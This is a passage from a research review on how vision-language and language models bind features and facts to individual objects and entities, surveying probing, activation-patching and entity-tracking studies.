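where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Some of this information may simply be about which features are present. Since the object list determines the feature list, one can subtract that part:

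$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z).$$

In the example, activations score 0 on both measures if they contain only the feature list, and 1 bit on both if they identify the picture.

To estimate $H(O \mid Z)$, Huang and colleagues train a probe that goes through the possible objects one by one and predicts whether each is present. The probe's average error, measured in bits, cannot be lower than the true uncertainty, apart from chance variation in the sample. A weak probe therefore makes the network look worse at binding than it is, and only that chance variation can make it look better.

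Their main test used scenes of 18 coloured shapes, chosen from 64 combinations of colour and shape. Specifying which 18 were present takes 39.9 bits. The patch tokens of DINOv2-Large together contained 36.8 of these bits (92.2%), and the token that summarises the whole image contained 19.4 (48.5%). With the information about features removed, the percentages are 94.1% and 42.4%. The results again depended on the form of the probe. A probe that only added up the numbers in the summary token recovered almost no binding information beyond the features (0.8%), while one that multiplied them recovered 37.9%.

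Binding became harder to recover when objects overlapped. Huang and colleagues rendered scenes of simple solids from lower and lower camera angles, so that the objects hid more of each other, and the recoverable share fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. For real photographs, the share was between 39.9% and 47.0%, depending on the model and the set of features. These later tests averaged the patch tokens, which discards detail, so their results are not comparable with the 94.1%.

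Vision-language models usually pass the patch tokens, not just the summary token, to a language model, so most of the binding information may be available to them. They still make mistakes that resemble illusory conjunctions. In a 2024 example that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a model had to describe one cell in a grid of patterns. It answered "a triangle with an X inside", which combined that cell with its neighbour. Splitting the grid into separate images made such errors much less common.

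### Finding an object's features through its place

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced some of these errors to a mechanism in Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. They gave the model an image of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the remaining one. Just before the answer, activations in the middle layers clustered by the missing object's position, whatever it looked like. A few layers later, they clustered by its colour and shape. The model appeared to locate the object first and then use its position to retrieve its features.

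To test this, the researchers copied the outputs of attention heads from one picture to another. Suppose the first picture has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption begins by mentioning the red square. The model should continue with "blue". In the second picture the objects have swapped places, but the caption and the right answer are the same. If a head carries the features of the missing object, copying its output from the second picture to the first should change nothing. If it carries the object's position, the copied output should direct the model to the left side of the first picture, where the red square is, and the answer should become "red". Copying the outputs of heads in layers 18 to 21 pushed the answer towards "red". Another group of heads, mostly in layers 21 to 27, carried the features.

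The researchers call the content-free position signals *position IDs*. They resemble the binding IDs that other researchers have found in text-only language models. Assouel and colleagues also edited them directly. They measured the average difference between the keys of objects at two positions,

$$D_{A \to B} = \mathbb{E}[k_B - k_A],$$

and added it to the keys of the object at A while subtracting it from those of the object at B. When they then asked for the colour of the shape at A, the model gave the colour of the shape at B. The edit was 93% to 99% effective, depending on the pair of positions, when they applied it in the layers that retrieve features. It was far less effective in earlier layers. This is strong evidence, because the hypothesis predicted which wrong answer the model would give.

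The model made more mistakes when objects shared features, and its position IDs were weaker in those scenes. On a grid of 16 objects, it described the missing one correctly 79% of the time when colours and shapes varied widely, and 59% when all 16 came from four colours and four shapes. When the researchers replaced the weak position ID in the less varied scenes with the average ID for the same position in the more varied scenes, accuracy rose to 70%, so weak position IDs explain about half the difference. The researchers do not know what weakens them, and they tested only this model.

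Like one of Pylyshyn's visual indexes, a position ID gives access to an object's features without describing them. But a visual index stays attached to an object as it moves, while a position ID marks a place. If two identical mugs swapped places between two pictures, the ID for "left" would lead to whichever mug was now on the left. To track objects, a model would need another process that updates the IDs as the objects move, and a single image cannot show whether the model has one.

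Some questions about which feature belongs to which object can be answered without binding. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, gave six small open models questions with three possible answers, then repeated the questions with a plain grey image. On 500 questions about parts and wholes, such as whether the man is wearing the pants or the pants are wearing the man, the models scored 66% to 95% without seeing the picture. With one wording of the questions, every model did better on the grey image than on the real one. Questions about an object's colour were a better test, since the real picture added 18 to 39 percentage points for the three models with a full breakdown. Treisman and Gelade's example of a blue sun in a yellow sky illustrates the same problem, and repeating the questions with a blank picture is an easy way to check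 for it.

### Pointing and counting

Counting requires a system to register each object once, even if all the objects look the same. Psychologists find that people can deal with crowded scenes by attending to one object at a time, and several research groups have tried to make vision-language models do something similar.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to find a green T, for example, its attention also went to green Ls and red Ts, much more than to shapes that shared neither feature with the target. The researchers then studied Molmo-7B, whose developers had trained it to write down the coordinates of each object before giving a total. Its internal attention also moved from one object to the next, although nobody had trained it to do so. A group of attention heads in layer 19 controlled the sequence.

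The researchers could make Molmo skip objects in its count by replacing the attention pattern for one object with that for a later one. Molmo then continued from the later object. When they inserted the pattern for an object that Molmo had already counted, it went on to the objects it had not yet reached instead of starting again from there. Molmo apparently keeps some record of how far it has got. This is a modest form of memory for individual objects, though it lasts only for one count of one unchanging picture.

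The researchers also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to count, using images with at most ten objects. The direct version gave the total straight away, while the pointing version first wrote each object's coordinates, colour and shape. Both learned the task, but on images of 11 to 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% while the pointing version still did well. In a search task, the researchers trained both versions on scenes with one target and tested them on scenes with several, which should be easier. Only the pointing version succeeded, so the direct version had probably learned a statistical shortcut. Both did worse on photographs. The method also needed thousands of prepared examples for each task, and the researchers doubt that this would work for a wide range of tasks.

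Asking a model to point helps much less if it hasn't been trained to do so. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models with a tool that draws a numbered tag wherever the model chooses. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, four models scored higher with the tool, but the improvement was statistically clear for only one, Qwen3-VL-32B, which rose from 65.6% to 78.9%. On pictures of dots, GPT-5 mini's score fell by 30 percentage points. Models that placed their tags inaccurately tended to do worse with the tool.

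Without the tool, the models' results differed widely. The second column of the table gives the largest number of dots up to which a model's answer was exact at least 80% of the time. The other columns give the percentage of exact answers.

| Model | Dots counted reliably | Up to 60 dots | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Photographs, 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100% | 88.9% | 52.0% |
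| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 96% | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 72% | 74.4% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 48% | 66.7% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 54% | 58.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 52% | 62.2% | 11.0% |

All the models ran at low reasoning effort where they had such a setting, so the figures are not upper limits.

Scores from 2025 are out of date. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o counted 10 to 20 flat shapes correctly 12% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.5%. Drawing three horizontal lines across the image and telling GPT-4o to scan it strip by strip raised its score to 38.8%. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (May 2026) summarised earlier evaluations as showing that such models struggle to give exact counts when there are about five or more objects. The best models no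 longer struggle in this way with simple dots, but several in the table still do. Photographs remain harder for all of them.

A correct total does not prove that a model picked out every dot, because a good estimate could also be correct. The tags give better evidence because Jia and colleagues could compare each one with the true positions of the objects. They counted objects without a tag, objects with two tags, and tags that marked no object. For every 100 objects in crowded photographs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite left 38.1 untagged and tagged 4.4 twice, while Gemini 3.1 Pro left 28.7 untagged and tagged 1.8 twice. These models rarely mistake one object for two but often miss objects, either because they never pick them out or because they stop too soon.

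The researchers also secretly erased one correct tag partway through. Gemini 3.7 Flash restored it in 84% of runs, and its final answer usually matched the number of tags on the screen. GPT-5 mini restored the tag in only 33% of runs. The tags therefore helped the stronger model reach its answer, rather than being added to an estimate it had made without them.

If a model registers each object exactly once, counting in the reverse order should give the same total. When Jia and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tag the objects in the same pictures in opposite directions, the two totals agreed 44% of the time, compared with 65% when it repeated the same direction. Part of the difference arose because the reverse direction was harder for the model. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the totals agreed 86% of the time in opposite directions and 87% in the same direction.

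## Finding how a language model binds facts to individuals

Language models have the same binding problem as image models, except that the individuals are the people and things mentioned in a text. For example, a model might be given the text "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Where does Bob live?" If it represented only which names and cities occur, it could only guess between Paris and Rome. It can't have learned the answer in training either, because this Bob exists only in the text. Whatever links Bob to Rome must therefore be in the activations that the model computes as it reads.

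### The binding ID hypothesis

Much of the later research starts from a hypothesis in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). The hypothesis is that the model attaches the same internal tag, called a *binding ID*, to both members of each pair. Alice and Paris get one tag, and Bob and Rome get another. The tag does not depend on which name or city it marks. To answer the question, the model finds Bob's tag and retrieves the city with the same tag.

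In the simplest version, the tag is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the word's content:

$$\text{name: } f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \text{city: } f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

where $e$ is the name, $a$ the city and $k$ the number of the pair. The tag vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ can differ, as long as the model can match them.

Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions of the hypothesis, mainly in LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. Their texts assigned people to countries and asked for the capital, but the same logic applies to the example of Alice and Bob.

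One prediction, which they called *factorizability*, was that everything the model uses about Alice's city is located at the word "Paris" and consists only of the city and its tag. To test this, they ran the model on a second text, such as "Carol lives in Oslo. Dan lives in Cairo", and copied the activations at "Oslo" over those at "Paris". As predicted, the model then placed Alice in Oslo and still placed Bob in Rome. When they also copied the activations for "Carol" over those for "Alice", the model placed Carol in Oslo, and its answers about Alice became roughly even guesses.

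The other prediction was *position independence*. If the model matches tags, it shouldn't matter where the words are in the text. In these models, researchers can edit a token's encoded position separately from the rest of its activations. Feng and Steinhardt swapped the encoded positions of "Alice" and "Bob". If the model used position to bind people to cities, the two answers would have swapped, but they barely changed. Giving a city a later position made it a slightly more likely answer, regardless of who lived there. The researchers regard this as a general bias towards later words.

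The most direct test moved the tags alone. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags of the first and second city by averaging over 500 samples,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\text{activation at second city} - \text{activation at first city}].$$

With enough different cities, the content averages out, leaving the difference between the tags, $\Delta$. The researchers added $\Delta$ to the activations at "Paris" and subtracted it from those at "Rome". If the hypothesis is right, the model should now place Alice in Rome and Bob in Paris.

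| Edit | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the tags of the two places | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the tags of the two names | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size to the places | 98% | 100% |

Accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's answer. If the edit had only damaged the binding, the model would have guessed and been right about half the time. Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers, which would be hard to explain if each edit had only disrupted the model.

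The tags also carried over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from other texts. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task and 87% with tags from texts that listed all the names before all the countries. It fell to 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes and 47% with tags from short biographies. Chance was 33%. The swaps worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, which they called direct binding.

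### The tags encode order of mention

These experiments showed that the tags work, but not how one tag differs from another. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the tags mainly encode order. They used lists of seven pairs that began, for example, "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". Using a standard method for finding the directions along which activations vary most, they found one in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B that arranged the boxes in the order the text introduced them.

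They then pushed the activation for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. The right answer was "coffee", the first item. After one step the model answered "stone", the second item, and after two steps "map", the third. Over the next four steps it answered "map" again, then "string", "watch" and "meat", skipping the fourth item, a coat. Dai and colleagues say the model repeats and skips items because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a fixed step can stop short of the next range or jump over it. In the running example, one step at "Alice" should change her city from Paris to Rome.

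The direction might have encoded token position instead of order, since words later in the order also appear later in the text. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues prepared control texts with filler such as "I will find out that" or a string of "ah, ah", which shifts the words to later positions without changing their order.

Tags can encode order and still be independent of position if the model computes the order as it processes the text and stores the result with each word. Changing the apparent position of "Bob" afterwards would then not change the stored order.

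A single number per pair is enough when the text states one fact about each person, but the same three researchers found a second number when the text states more. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used passages such as "Alice was born in Lyon and lives in Paris. Bob was born in Milan and lives in Rome". In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the activations for the cities formed a grid. One direction encoded the person each city belonged to, and the other encoded the relation, such as birthplace or home. When the researchers moved a city's activation around this grid, the model favoured that city as the answer most strongly when the activation was in its own cell, and less the further it moved away. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions made the model much less accurate, while disturbing them along random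 directions had little or no effect.

### Looking back for the answer

Dai and colleagues had shown that order controls the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps by which Llama 3 70B gets from the question to the answer. The model reads a story in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answers a question about what one of them believes a container holds.

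They describe a repeated pattern that they call a *lookback*. The model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the *address*, sits at an earlier token next to some content that may be needed later. The other copy, the *pointer*, ends up at the token where the model needs that content. Attention compares the pointer, as a query, with the addresses, as keys, and brings back the content stored beside the matching address. Applied to Alice and Bob, with the layers in which they found each step, the process is as follows:

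1. The model encodes at "Alice" and "Bob" that they are the first and second person (layers 20 to 34).
2. It copies this information to the cities, so the activations at "Rome" contain both "second person" and "second city" (layers 33 to 38).
3. When the question mentions Bob, the last token receives the pointer "second person". The model matches it with the address at "Rome" and brings back "second city", but not yet the word "Rome" (by layer 34).
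4. The model uses "second city" as a new pointer and retrieves the word "Rome" (layers 52 to 56).

If the model retrieves "second city" before "Rome", copying activations from another text should sometimes make it give an answer that is wrong for both texts. A second text could read "Bob lives in Oslo. Alice lives in Cairo. Where does Bob live?", where the right answer is the first city. An experimenter can then copy the last token's activations from the run on this text into the run on the original text. If the activations come from late layers, after the model has retrieved the word, the answer should become Oslo. If they come from the layers in between, they carry only "first city", and the model should look up the first city of the original text and answer Paris.

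The equivalent happened in the researchers' stories. Activations from layers 34 to 52 consistently produced the answer that was wrong for both stories, while activations from later than layer 56 produced the second story's answer in all 80 test cases. The experiment used only two-character stories whose questions the model had answered correctly.

### Three ways to find Bob's city

Short lists may give a misleading picture, because "first" and "second" are easy to tell apart and "eleventh" and "twelfth" are not. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 pairs and found that models retrieve answers in three ways:

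- The *positional* mechanism uses the place in the list. Bob is in the second sentence, so the answer is the second city.
- The *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question. The activations at "Rome" contain the name "Bob", so the model can search for the city marked "Bob".
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step has already found.

The model needs the reflexive mechanism when the question gives the city and asks for the person. To answer "Who lives in Rome?", it has to retrieve "Bob". But a transformer of this kind can only attend to earlier tokens, and "Rome" comes after "Bob", so the activations at "Bob" can't contain the city. The lexical mechanism therefore fails, and the model has to point to Bob some other way.

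In an ordinary text, all three mechanisms give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by designing pairs of texts for which the answers differ. Here is a version with the running example extended to four people:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Alice lives in Paris | Bob lives in Oslo |
| Second sentence | Bob lives in Rome | Alice lives in Rome |
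| Third sentence | Carol lives in Oslo | Carol lives in Paris |
| Fourth sentence | Dan lives in Cairo | Dan lives in Cairo |
| Question | Where does Dan live? | Where does Bob live? |

They ran the model on the second text, copied the last token's activations from just before the model retrieved the answer, and inserted them into the run on the original text. If the activations contain "first sentence", the answer becomes Paris. If they contain "Bob", it becomes Rome. If they contain a pointer to Oslo, it becomes Oslo. If they contain nothing relevant, the answer stays Cairo.

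With 20 pairs, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from places close to the one the positional mechanism predicted, as if the model had only an approximate position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms gave more precise information there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

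They summarised the mixture in a formula that gives a score to each possible answer $i$ in the list:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of nearby answers. Its width $\sigma$ is greatest in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single answer. The weights and the width come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour.

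On new combinations of places, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. An account that used position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely. This comparison slightly understates how well position predicts Gemma's answers, because the position-only account put all its probability on one answer and so was penalized heavily for near misses. Spreading that probability over nearby positions in a bell curve, without adding other mechanisms, raised the score to between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which member of the group the question asked for.

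"Oslo" is also the correct answer to the second text, so the copied activations might have contained the word itself rather than a pointer. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with second texts whose answer did not appear in the original. The model no longer gave that answer, as expected if the activations contained a pointer, because the original text had no such word to retrieve. When they copied the activations one layer later, after retrieval, the model did give the answer.

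Adding about 10,000 tokens of unrelated sentences between the pairs weakened the lexical mechanism and almost eliminated positional information for every pair in the first half of the list except the first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### Where the positional account holds

Gur-Arieh and colleagues inspected the results for each position and found that the positional account is weak in the middle of a list. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, automated the search for such failures. They gave Gemma 2 2B lists of ten groups and connected two texts if copying activations between them, in both directions, had the effect that the positional account predicts. Only 24% of the possible pairs were connected. The method then searched for a large set of texts that were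 nearly all connected to one another. This set consisted mainly of questions about the first three groups and the last one, and left out most questions about the six in between.

Gemma answered over 98% of these questions correctly, and the analysis used only correct answers. The model can therefore find the answer in the middle, but the explanation of how it does so fails there.

Two classifiers predicted where the positional account would work, one using features of the model's activations and the other using the group's place in the list. Swaps had the predicted effect 98% of the time in the texts selected by the classifier that used activations, compared with 90% for the one that used place. Something other than place must therefore also affect which mechanism the model uses.

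The mixture also depends on how a model encodes position. Most of the models in the earlier studies encode it in the same way in every layer. Some newer designs vary this, for instance by leaving position out of the layers that attend to the whole text. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, compared 22 models on 29 binding tasks and calculated how often the positional mechanism determined the answer relative to the other two:

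$$r_{\text{pos}} = \frac{\text{positional}}{\text{lexical} + \text{reflexive}}.$$

All 13 models with uniform encoding had a ratio of 0.59 or more, and all nine newer designs had a ratio of 0.53 or less. The gap between the groups is small, but at the extremes, the positional mechanism accounted for 65% of the classified answers in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

These models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three small models that differed only in design. Removing position from the layers that can attend to the whole text cut the positional share from 17.6% to 10.0% and raised the lexical share from 56.6% to 68.6%. Limiting how far back some layers could attend, without removing position, had no such effect.

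The design without position in those layers was better at collecting several relevant items from a long text, but worse when the text contained similar items that were competing answers to the same question. This matters for telling individuals apart because a mechanism that searches for content works like a label, and a label can't distinguish between several things that fit it.

### Wrong answers despite the right information

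A model can also answer wrongly even when its activations contain the right binding. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of a series of characters. At the tokens describing one character, a probe could recover both that character's trait and the previous character's. The two traits were encoded in different directions, so they did not get mixed up.

The model used information about the previous character only for some questions. Suppose the text reads "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Altering the information about Alice in the activations at Bob's sentence changed the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?" It had no effect on the model's answers about which character was tall or whether anyone was tall. For those questions, the model relied on the activations at Alice's sentence.

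Bogdan and Lindsey then tried sentences that force two bindings onto one word: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." People easily understand that Bob prepares drinks. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and several much larger models made regular mistakes. When each fact had its own sentence, most models were almost perfect. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both now about a year old, answered the difficult version correctly most consistently. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these two models may have developed more sophisticated ways to bind facts, but they compared only the models' answers, not their activations.

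Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, measured how often a model's activations contain the right binding when its answer is wrong. They gave 16 small and medium-sized open models eight pairs in the style of "Bob: Rome", then 64 random tokens as a distraction, then a question about one of the pairs. Two of the models made too few mistakes to analyse. For the other 14, a probe on the activations recovered the right answer for an average of 32% of the model's mistakes, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight answers.

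The probe might have picked up which words the text contained, or which came last. To rule this out, the researchers kept the list fixed and changed only the question. The output changed with the question, so the probe was reading something about the queried pair.

A disagreement between the probe and the model's answer is a warning sign. Ravulapalli and colleagues turned it into a score,

$$c = \begin{cases} +\text{probe's confidence} & \text{if probe and answer agree} \\ -\text{probe's confidence} & \text{if they disagree.} \end{cases}$$

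This score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's confidence did. But it was not clearly better than measuring how widely the model's probabilities are spread over the possible answers, which is simpler and needs no access to the activations.

The activations were more useful for correcting mistakes. Whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's, the researchers pushed the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, without using the correct answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32.3% to 75.2%, while Qwen2.5-14B improved only from 89.0% to 89.7%. Pushing in a random direction corrected far fewer mistakes.

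The repair also made between 3% and 36% of correct answers wrong, depending on the model, because the probe sometimes makes mistakes on questions the model gets right. The task was artificial, with single-word answers, and the probe recovered little when a later instruction had overwritten the original pairing.

### What makes binding mechanisms emerge in training

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied what makes language models develop binding IDs without being programmed to. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The words were arbitrary and the pairings changed every time, so a network could not succeed by memorising pairings.

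They measured the mechanism by its *flip rate*, the share of cases in which exchanging the two binding IDs inside the network makes it give the other person's attribute. In the running example, a flip would change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

The flip rate was 23% when the training vocabulary had only five words, and close to 100% for all the larger vocabularies. It was also 100% when every word could be either a name or an attribute, but fell to 44% when each word always had the same role during training. Networks seem to develop general tags when the training data rule out easier solutions.

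The architecture made much less difference. A plain network without attention, which processed the whole sequence at once, also had a flip rate of 100%. On a related task, continuing abstract patterns, the plain network needed about twice as much training as a transformer to reach top accuracy. Some networks whose training on that task had little variety first learned a statistical shortcut, and developed the more general mechanism only long after their answers were accurate. Accurate answers early in training would therefore not have shown which mechanism a network used.

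These were small networks trained on one task at a time. Ordinary text is far more varied than any of the training sets, so the result makes it less surprising that large language models have binding IDs. However, Li and Webb did not test how the mechanism develops in such models.

### Is a binding ID an object file?

Like Pylyshyn's visual indexes, a binding ID marks something without describing it. Researchers can use the same difference vector to swap the homes that the model assigns to any two people, whatever their names and wherever they live. They can edit the ID and the content separately in the model, much as an object file has one part that picks out the object and another that holds its features. The grid that Dai and colleagues found in 2026 adds to the resemblance because it groups several facts about Bob under one number. The editing experiments also show that models use these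 IDs.

However, being second in a list is a fact about the text, not about Bob. If someone reversed the two sentences, Bob would get the tag Alice has now. The same problem arises in vision-language models, with places in a picture instead of places in a list. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats both cases as forms of variable binding.

This objection doesn't rule out object files, because a tag assigned by order of mention can still stay with an individual. Tickets at a shop counter are numbered by order of arrival, but each customer keeps the same ticket while walking around the shop. An object file is like that ticket, and unlike a theatre seat number, which stays with the seat whoever sits there. The question is therefore whether Bob keeps his tag when the text mentions him again in a different order.

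Position independence is some evidence for the ticket, because Bob's tag stayed with him when Feng and Steinhardt edited his position. But they edited only a single mention. The model can use the name to connect the Bob in the question with the Bob in the earlier sentence, because each name belonged to one individual in all these experiments. It could then use "Bob" as a label, as the participant in Santore and Shapiro's study used "robot". Enouen and Galhotra's results suggest that newer designs rely more on content such as names.

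Binding IDs also differ in how they last. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) used texts in which two things each had colours, and tested whether the activations at a later mention of one thing contained its own colours more clearly than the other's. Its own colours were only slightly clearer in both models tested, and the difference disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The study concludes that the model retrieves the binding from the original sentence when a question requires it, instead of keeping a lasting record.

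Short duration alone would not disqualify binding IDs, since human object files are temporary too. But a language model needs continued access to the activations from the sentence about Bob, and it loses the binding if that sentence drops out of the text in view, whereas Pylyshyn and Storm's participants kept following their crosses after the opening display had gone. Object files also survive changes to an object's features, and *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examines a comparable case where a story swaps the contents of boxes.

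On this evidence, a binding ID is closer to a numbered entry in a list than to a full object file. The experiments so far cannot settle the matter, because they introduce each individual once and usually under a unique name. A better test would use people whom the text does not name and would change the order in which it mentions them:

"One man lives in Rome. Another man lives in Oslo. The man from Oslo has a dog, and the other man has a cat. Where does the man with the cat live?"

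The man from Rome comes first in the opening sentences and second in the sentence about pets. If a tag belongs to an individual, the activations at "the other man" should contain the same tag as those at "One man". If a tag only marks a place in a list, they should contain the tag from "Another man" or a new one.

Researchers could then intervene to test whether the model uses the tag to link the two mentions. They would replace the tag at "the other man" with the one from "Another man" and leave everything else unchanged. If the tag works like an object file, the model should now answer that the cat is in Oslo. If it still answers Rome, it must be connecting the two mentions in some other way.

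## Testing whether bindings survive changes in a story

The facts never changed in the previous section's texts, where Bob lived in Rome from the first sentence to the question. If Bob moves to Oslo halfway through a story, a model has to answer "Oslo" even though the sentence about Rome is still in the text.

A model could track changes in a story in two ways. It could keep a *running record*, revising its representation of who lives where after every sentence, so that its activations always describe the current situation. Or it could *gather when asked*, leaving each fact with the sentence that stated it and working out where Bob lives only when a question mentions Bob. An object file is a running record of one object, because it holds the object's current features before anyone asks about them. The two methods often give the same answers, so telling them apart requires either looking inside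 the model or finding cases where one should fail.

### The box task

Most studies of this question use a task that Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations, each of which puts objects into a box, removes them or moves them to another box. Here is a shortened example:

"The key is in Box 0, the cup is in Box 1 and the sock is in Box 2. Put the coin into Box 1. Remove the sock from Box 2. Move the key from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the"

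The model has to continue with the cup, the coin and the key, in any order. An answer that omits an object or adds one counts as wrong.

The design blocks several shortcuts. Any of the 100 possible objects could plausibly be in any box, so general knowledge doesn't help. No operation simply empties a box, because a model could then ignore everything that came before. Each operation affects at most two boxes, so a model can get many boxes right just by repeating the opening description. Kim and Schuster therefore reported results separately for boxes whose contents had changed.

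They took this last precaution because of an earlier claim. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues trained a probe on the activations that two language models, T5 and BART, produced when given text about beakers of coloured liquid. The probe correctly predicted the states of about 75% of the beakers, which suggested that the models kept a record of the scene. Kim and Schuster reanalysed the results and found that 87.6% of the cases were trivial, because the beaker either had not changed or had ended up empty. On the remaining cases, the probe was right 3.1% of the time.

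The evidence from games was better. Networks trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello developed internal representations of the board, and their predictions depended on these representations. Another network learned to predict legal chess moves from earlier moves. But predicting moves in a game requires tracking the position at every move, so training on games rewards a running record much more directly than training on ordinary text does. Accurate prediction also does not guarantee a coherent record. Transformers trained on routes through a city predicted almost perfectly, but their internal maps made no spatial sense.

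On the box task, GPT-3 and the smaller Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the opening description. Only GPT-3.5 did clearly better than an informed guess. It still got more than a quarter of answers right after seven operations on the same box. GPT-3.5's developers had trained it on large amounts of computer code, in which the values of variables change constantly. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) later extended the comparison to open models.

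One variation came close to testing whether the model tracks individual objects. The text included a big brain and a small brain, but used only "the brain" when the box in question held just one of them. Identifying which brain was meant therefore required tracking the box's contents. GPT-3.5 did better than chance, but its advantage shrank quickly as the number of operations grew.

The task's artificial style may make models look worse than they are. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested language models and 48 people on short, readable stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. People scored 79.3% when choosing between answers, and did worse as the number of objects and places grew. Models matched human accuracy at 410 million parameters, and two 2024 models with about 70 billion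 parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were nearly perfect. Replacing the objects' names with invented words made little difference.

The comparison favours the models because they have access to the whole story while answering, whereas people had 40 seconds to read it before the question appeared. The questions were also easier in one respect, because they asked where an object was rather than what a place contained. The latest sentence about the object may be enough to answer them.

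### Looking for a running record

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of the box task, examined what a model's activations contain just before it answers. The study compared two sets of probes. The first set predicted, for each of the 100 possible objects, which of the seven boxes held it, if any. If the model keeps a running record of the scene, these probes should be accurate whichever box the question is about. The second set predicted only whether each object was in the box the question mentioned.

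In CodeLlama-13B, the first set of probes stayed below 0.3 accuracy in every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the second set reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). Both figures cover only objects that the text mentions. A third set easily identified which objects the text had mentioned, so the model had information about the other boxes' objects, but not sorted by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the models gather facts about one box when the question arrives.

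Tang and colleagues found that, in both models, the contents of a box before and after each operation were most recoverable in roughly the same layers, as one would expect if the model combines all the relevant operations at once. If a model gathered the facts but processed them in order, it might work out the contents of Box 1 after the first operation in one layer and after the second in a later layer. The earlier contents should then be easiest to recover from earlier layers.

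The figure of 0.9 overstates how complete the gathered information is. Most of the mentioned objects are not in the queried box, so a probe can score well by often answering "no". For CodeLlama, the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and were right about 57% of the objects they placed there.

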